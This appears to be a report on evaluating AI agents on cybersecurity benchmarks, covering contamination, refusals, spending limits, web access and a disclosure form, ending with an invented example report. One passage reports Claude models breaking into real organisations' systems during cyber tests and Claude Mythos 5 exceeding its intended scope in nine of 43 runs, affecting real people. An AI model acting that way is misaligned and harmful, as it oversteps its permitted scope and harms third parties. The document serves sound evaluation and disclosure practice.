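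Counting the flaws an agent finds also takes labour. Wang and colleagues had to examine 72 crashes by hand to identify 25 distinct flaws, because several crashes can have the same cause and some don't matter for security. They then had to report every flaw to the project's maintainers. An agent that finds hundreds of flaws would give the evaluator far more to check and report, and the maintainers far more to fix.

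## Reporting a score and deciding what it shows

The score also depends on the test conditions, whichever flaws an evaluator uses. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench, the set of hacking-competition puzzles. The model refused about 90% of its attempts and solved 9.4% of the puzzles. In a later run, on 23 July 2026, it solved 87.2%. OpenAI had verified the researchers' account before the second run, which probably made refusals rarer, although other things may also have changed.

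### What a reader needs beside the score

A reader judging contamination most needs the score on post-cutoff items alone. Szolnoki and Antal expect everyone who uses JavaVulBench to report two scores, one for the full test and one for the items whose CVEs became public after the model's cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 0.444 on the full test and 0.480 on the post-cutoff items. Both scores come from the same run, so reporting the second adds almost no work for an evaluator.

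The two scores may differ because the later flaws are easier or harder, so Szolnoki and Antal go too far in saying that the second score prevents readers from confusing memorisation with generalisation. Having both scores at least lets readers ask why they differ. Readers also need the number of items behind each score. Of the 12,139 items in JavaVulBench, 4,945 are clean for Claude Sonnet 4, but the researchers tested the model on a sample of only 200. About 80 of those would be clean if the sample had the same mix.

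The report should also give each item's date, the exact model version and its stated cutoff. Others can then re-sort the items if a developer corrects the cutoff or someone finds that a patch came out earlier than the evaluator thought.

A report should also state how much help the agent had, including what the evaluator told it about each flaw and how many attempts it was allowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, gives results for SRE-Bench, where agents work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four.

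Spending limits can change a comparison between models. Kassianik and colleagues recalculated the scores from finished Cybench runs as if each attempt had stopped after $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 94.0% to 91.5%, so the gap between their scores nearly doubled.

An agent's results also vary between runs, because a small early difference can change its later steps. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, recommend repeating each test and reporting the average, the spread, the running time, the cost and the number of distinct flaws found across all runs. A company that plans to run an agent every week may prefer one that finds two new flaws each time to one that keeps finding the same three.

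Reports should list refusals separately. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% in Kassianik and colleagues' Cybench test because it refused all 117 attempts, so the score reflects its safeguards and doesn't measure its ability. The label on a score can also obscure which safeguards were active. OpenAI's announcement lists 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 on ExploitGym, but a footnote attributes the score to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

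Evaluators can be honestly mistaken about whether a model had web access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that had also been online. Evaluators would have reported "no web access" for any of these tests. They should therefore report how they checked, such as by reading network logs.

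Evaluators could also estimate how well a model does from memory alone. Kassianik and colleagues tested models on BOTS v1, a set of questions from 2017 about a company's security logs, then asked the same questions without the logs or any tools. GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%, but GPT-5.6 Terra earned only 18.4%. Models may be able to guess some answers from the questions, though that would help all of them to some extent. The researchers consider the differences between the scores consistent with contamination but not proof of it. For a vulnerability test, evaluators could report, for example, how often a model names the vulnerable function when given only the project's name and version.

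### A form for disclosing contamination

The disclosure form by Angulo and colleagues covers several of these items in four fields:

- **Strata:** the scores for named groups of items, with the size of each group. In a vulnerability test, the obvious groups are the items from before and after the cutoff.
- **Elicitation budget:** how hard the evaluator tried to get a good result, including the agent software and its version, the spending limit, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them.
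- **Contamination controls:** a separate entry for each of the five types of contamination, which can be "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
- **Regeneration:** whether other people can use a published procedure to make fresh items when the old ones leak.

An evaluator who enters "unknown" should say whether the answer can't be verified (like the contents of a closed model's training data), wasn't checked, or is known but can't be published. The reason helps readers interpret the entry. Evaluators can find out for themselves whether an agent looked up an answer, so "unknown" for that question usually means that nobody checked, but only the developer can answer most questions about training data.

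An evaluator can enter "controlled" on the form for answers an agent obtains during the test only after removing answers from the test environment, blocking web access, reading the logs, and monitoring the environment's boundary from outside. Angulo and colleagues break this rule in their own example, where they enter "controlled" because the network was off and someone had read the transcripts. Nobody monitored the boundary, so the correct entry is "unknown". They kept the mistake to demonstrate a program that flags weak entries.

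The form depends on honest evaluators, because outsiders can't verify most of the entries. It also has no field for faulty grading, which can matter more than contamination for patches.

### How much evaluators disclose now

Angulo and colleagues also audited current practice. Two coders from outside the team read 41 documents: system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models), benchmark papers and third-party reports. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document. After exclusions, the results cover 38 documents.

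Five of the 38 (13%) fully reported the elicitation budget, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The 12 system cards did worst. None of them fully reported any field, although all 12 gave some information about the budget.

The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The median kappa across the eight questions was 0.21. When one coder repeated some of the work, kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.84.

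This disagreement seriously weakens the 13% figure. For eleven documents, one coder thought the agent software was identified well enough and the other did not. One of the paper's authors settled the disputes by counting all eleven as partial reports. Counting them as full reports would have raised the share from 13% to 42%.

The finding that no document covers all five types is much firmer. To cover them all, a document would have to state whether the test's sources were public, and by either coder's answers, no document fully did so. Kappa for this question was 0.00 even though the coders gave the same answer for 79% of documents, because almost every answer was "absent" and chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. For tests built from public flaws, whether the sources were public is the most important information on the form.

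The audit is less informative about cyber tests in particular. If the first score in a system card came from a general science quiz, the coders ignored any controls the developer described later for its cyber tests.

### What developers and a government institute reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results in its cyber section from ExploitBench, which tests whether an agent can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the agent receives a description and the patch and has five attempts to write an exploit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI believes contamination may have inflated the score, because the model had been exposed to old vulnerabilities.

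OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's cutoff, between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it. For judging how well Astra handles a flaw it has not read about, this score is better evidence than the 100%. During the test, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

The 61-point difference between the two scores does not measure contamination, because the tests differ in other ways. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, and its targets are older versions of V8. The newer test includes official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of its 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit fully. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI attributes some of that drop to a limit of 300 turns, since the model reached 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. With only 20 flaws in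 the sample, Astra's 39.0% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 60%.

In the cyber section, OpenAI says the 20 flaws came after the model's cutoff but does not give the cutoff date, so outsiders can't check the split. It also reports 42.4% on ExploitGym and 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, without separate scores for post-cutoff flaws, though its warning about old vulnerabilities applies to those tests too. It does describe ExploitGym's other conditions well, explaining that agents worked offline and could not install packages.

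Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a training-data cutoff of June 2026 and says the two models share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. One of its cyber tests is ExploitGym, which appeared in May 2026, so readers can work out that any of the benchmark's flaws could have been in the training data. The models were current for only about ten weeks before Anthropic released their successors on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026), so a score labelled just "Claude Mythos" would soon have been ambiguous.

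The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, used to give agents internet access in its cyber tests as standard. In its test of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in these tests. Comparisons between the institute's earlier and later scores need to account for this change, because agents in the earlier tests could have looked up whatever was public.

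### Whether recall counts as ability

OpenAI illustrates contamination with an ExploitBench task in which Astra received the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to exploit that flaw. Astra then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run its own code on the target. People disagree about whether a success like this should count.

One argument for discounting an agent's success at exploiting a publicly explained flaw is that it is weak evidence that the agent can find an unknown one. The agent's memory of CVE-2024-0517 is also of no use to an attacker if the target has installed the fix.

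But many attackers don't need a new flaw, because their targets run old software. Astra did take control of the program it was given, and the same method could work against an organisation that had put off its updates. On this view, remembering many old flaws is part of what makes a model dangerous, and a score that left out what the model remembers would understate the risk.

At least one outside evaluator counts this kind of success. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs FrontierCyber, a benchmark of real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that an agent may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one, depending on the challenge. The tests ran without public internet access, so an agent could use a known flaw only by remembering it or working it out afresh. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, a total that combines successes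 with new and known flaws.

A model's memory of old flaws gives attackers some advantage, though less than it would if they couldn't look the flaws up themselves. An agent with web access could have found CVE-2024-0517 in a public database, but it would first have had to know what to search for, and a database entry rarely includes a working exploit. Astra had to recognise that the remembered flaw fitted the target and then get an exploit working. The run is therefore evidence of some skill at exploitation, even though the choice of flaw came from memory.

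Both sides are right about different claims, as the definition of contamination by Angulo and colleagues allows. An evaluator should therefore state the claim first and then choose the score:

| Claim | Does recall count? | Most relevant score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can find unknown flaws in unpublished code | No | Discovery of post-cutoff flaws, or confirmed new finds |
| The agent can exploit one particular flaw | Only general technique | Successes through that flaw, without a published exploit |
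| The agent could break into systems that lack recent updates | Yes | Successes through any flaw, with web access if an attacker would have it |
| One model is more skilled than another | No | Results on flaws that became public after both cutoffs |

By this table, Astra's run with CVE-2024-0517 is a failure for the second claim and a success for the third.

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. A model can qualify by developing exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench can't establish that it meets this criterion, because all 41 flaws in the benchmark were already known. OpenAI had more relevant evidence from a trial in which its experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. The model found several unknown flaws in a browser and, after 41 hours in total, had an exploit that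 worked on the official release.

### An example report

The model, test and results in this report are invented. The report follows the four-field form, with extra rows for the details a vulnerability test needs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can find unreported flaws in open-source server software |
| Model | Model A, version of 1 August 2026, run on the evaluator's own computers |
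| Stated cutoff | 31 March 2026 |
| Item dates | June 2019 to September 2026, counted from the first public trace of each flaw, including its patch |
| Score on all flaws | 96 of 240 (40%) |
| Score on pre-cutoff flaws | 82 of 190 (43%) |
| Score on post-cutoff flaws | 14 of 50 (28%; 95% interval 17% to 42%) |
| Information given | The vulnerable code only |
| Elicitation budget | A public agent, version 2.1; one attempt per flaw; limit of $5 or two hours |
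| Refusals | 3, counted as failures |
| Web access | None; firewall records show no outside connections |
| Direct contamination | Controlled: the evaluator has never published the tasks |
| Derivative contamination | Not controlled: every flaw has a public advisory and patch |
| Temporal contamination | Unknown (unverifiable): the developer states a cutoff but has not said whether later training used newer documents |
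| Distributional contamination | Unknown (not assessed): the evaluator did not repeat the test on altered code |
| Acquired contamination | Controlled: the evaluator removed later code changes, read all the logs, and monitored the network from outside the test |
| Regeneration | The evaluator has published the scripts that build tasks from new advisories |

The claim is about unreported flaws, so the 28% is the relevant score, and it could easily be ten points too high or too low. The measured gap of 15 points between the earlier and later flaws is consistent with a true gap of anywhere from zero to about 28 points, so the result doesn't show how much memory helped. A company worried about servers it has not updated would start from the 40% instead. It would also want the evaluator to repeat the test with web access, because a real attacker would have it.
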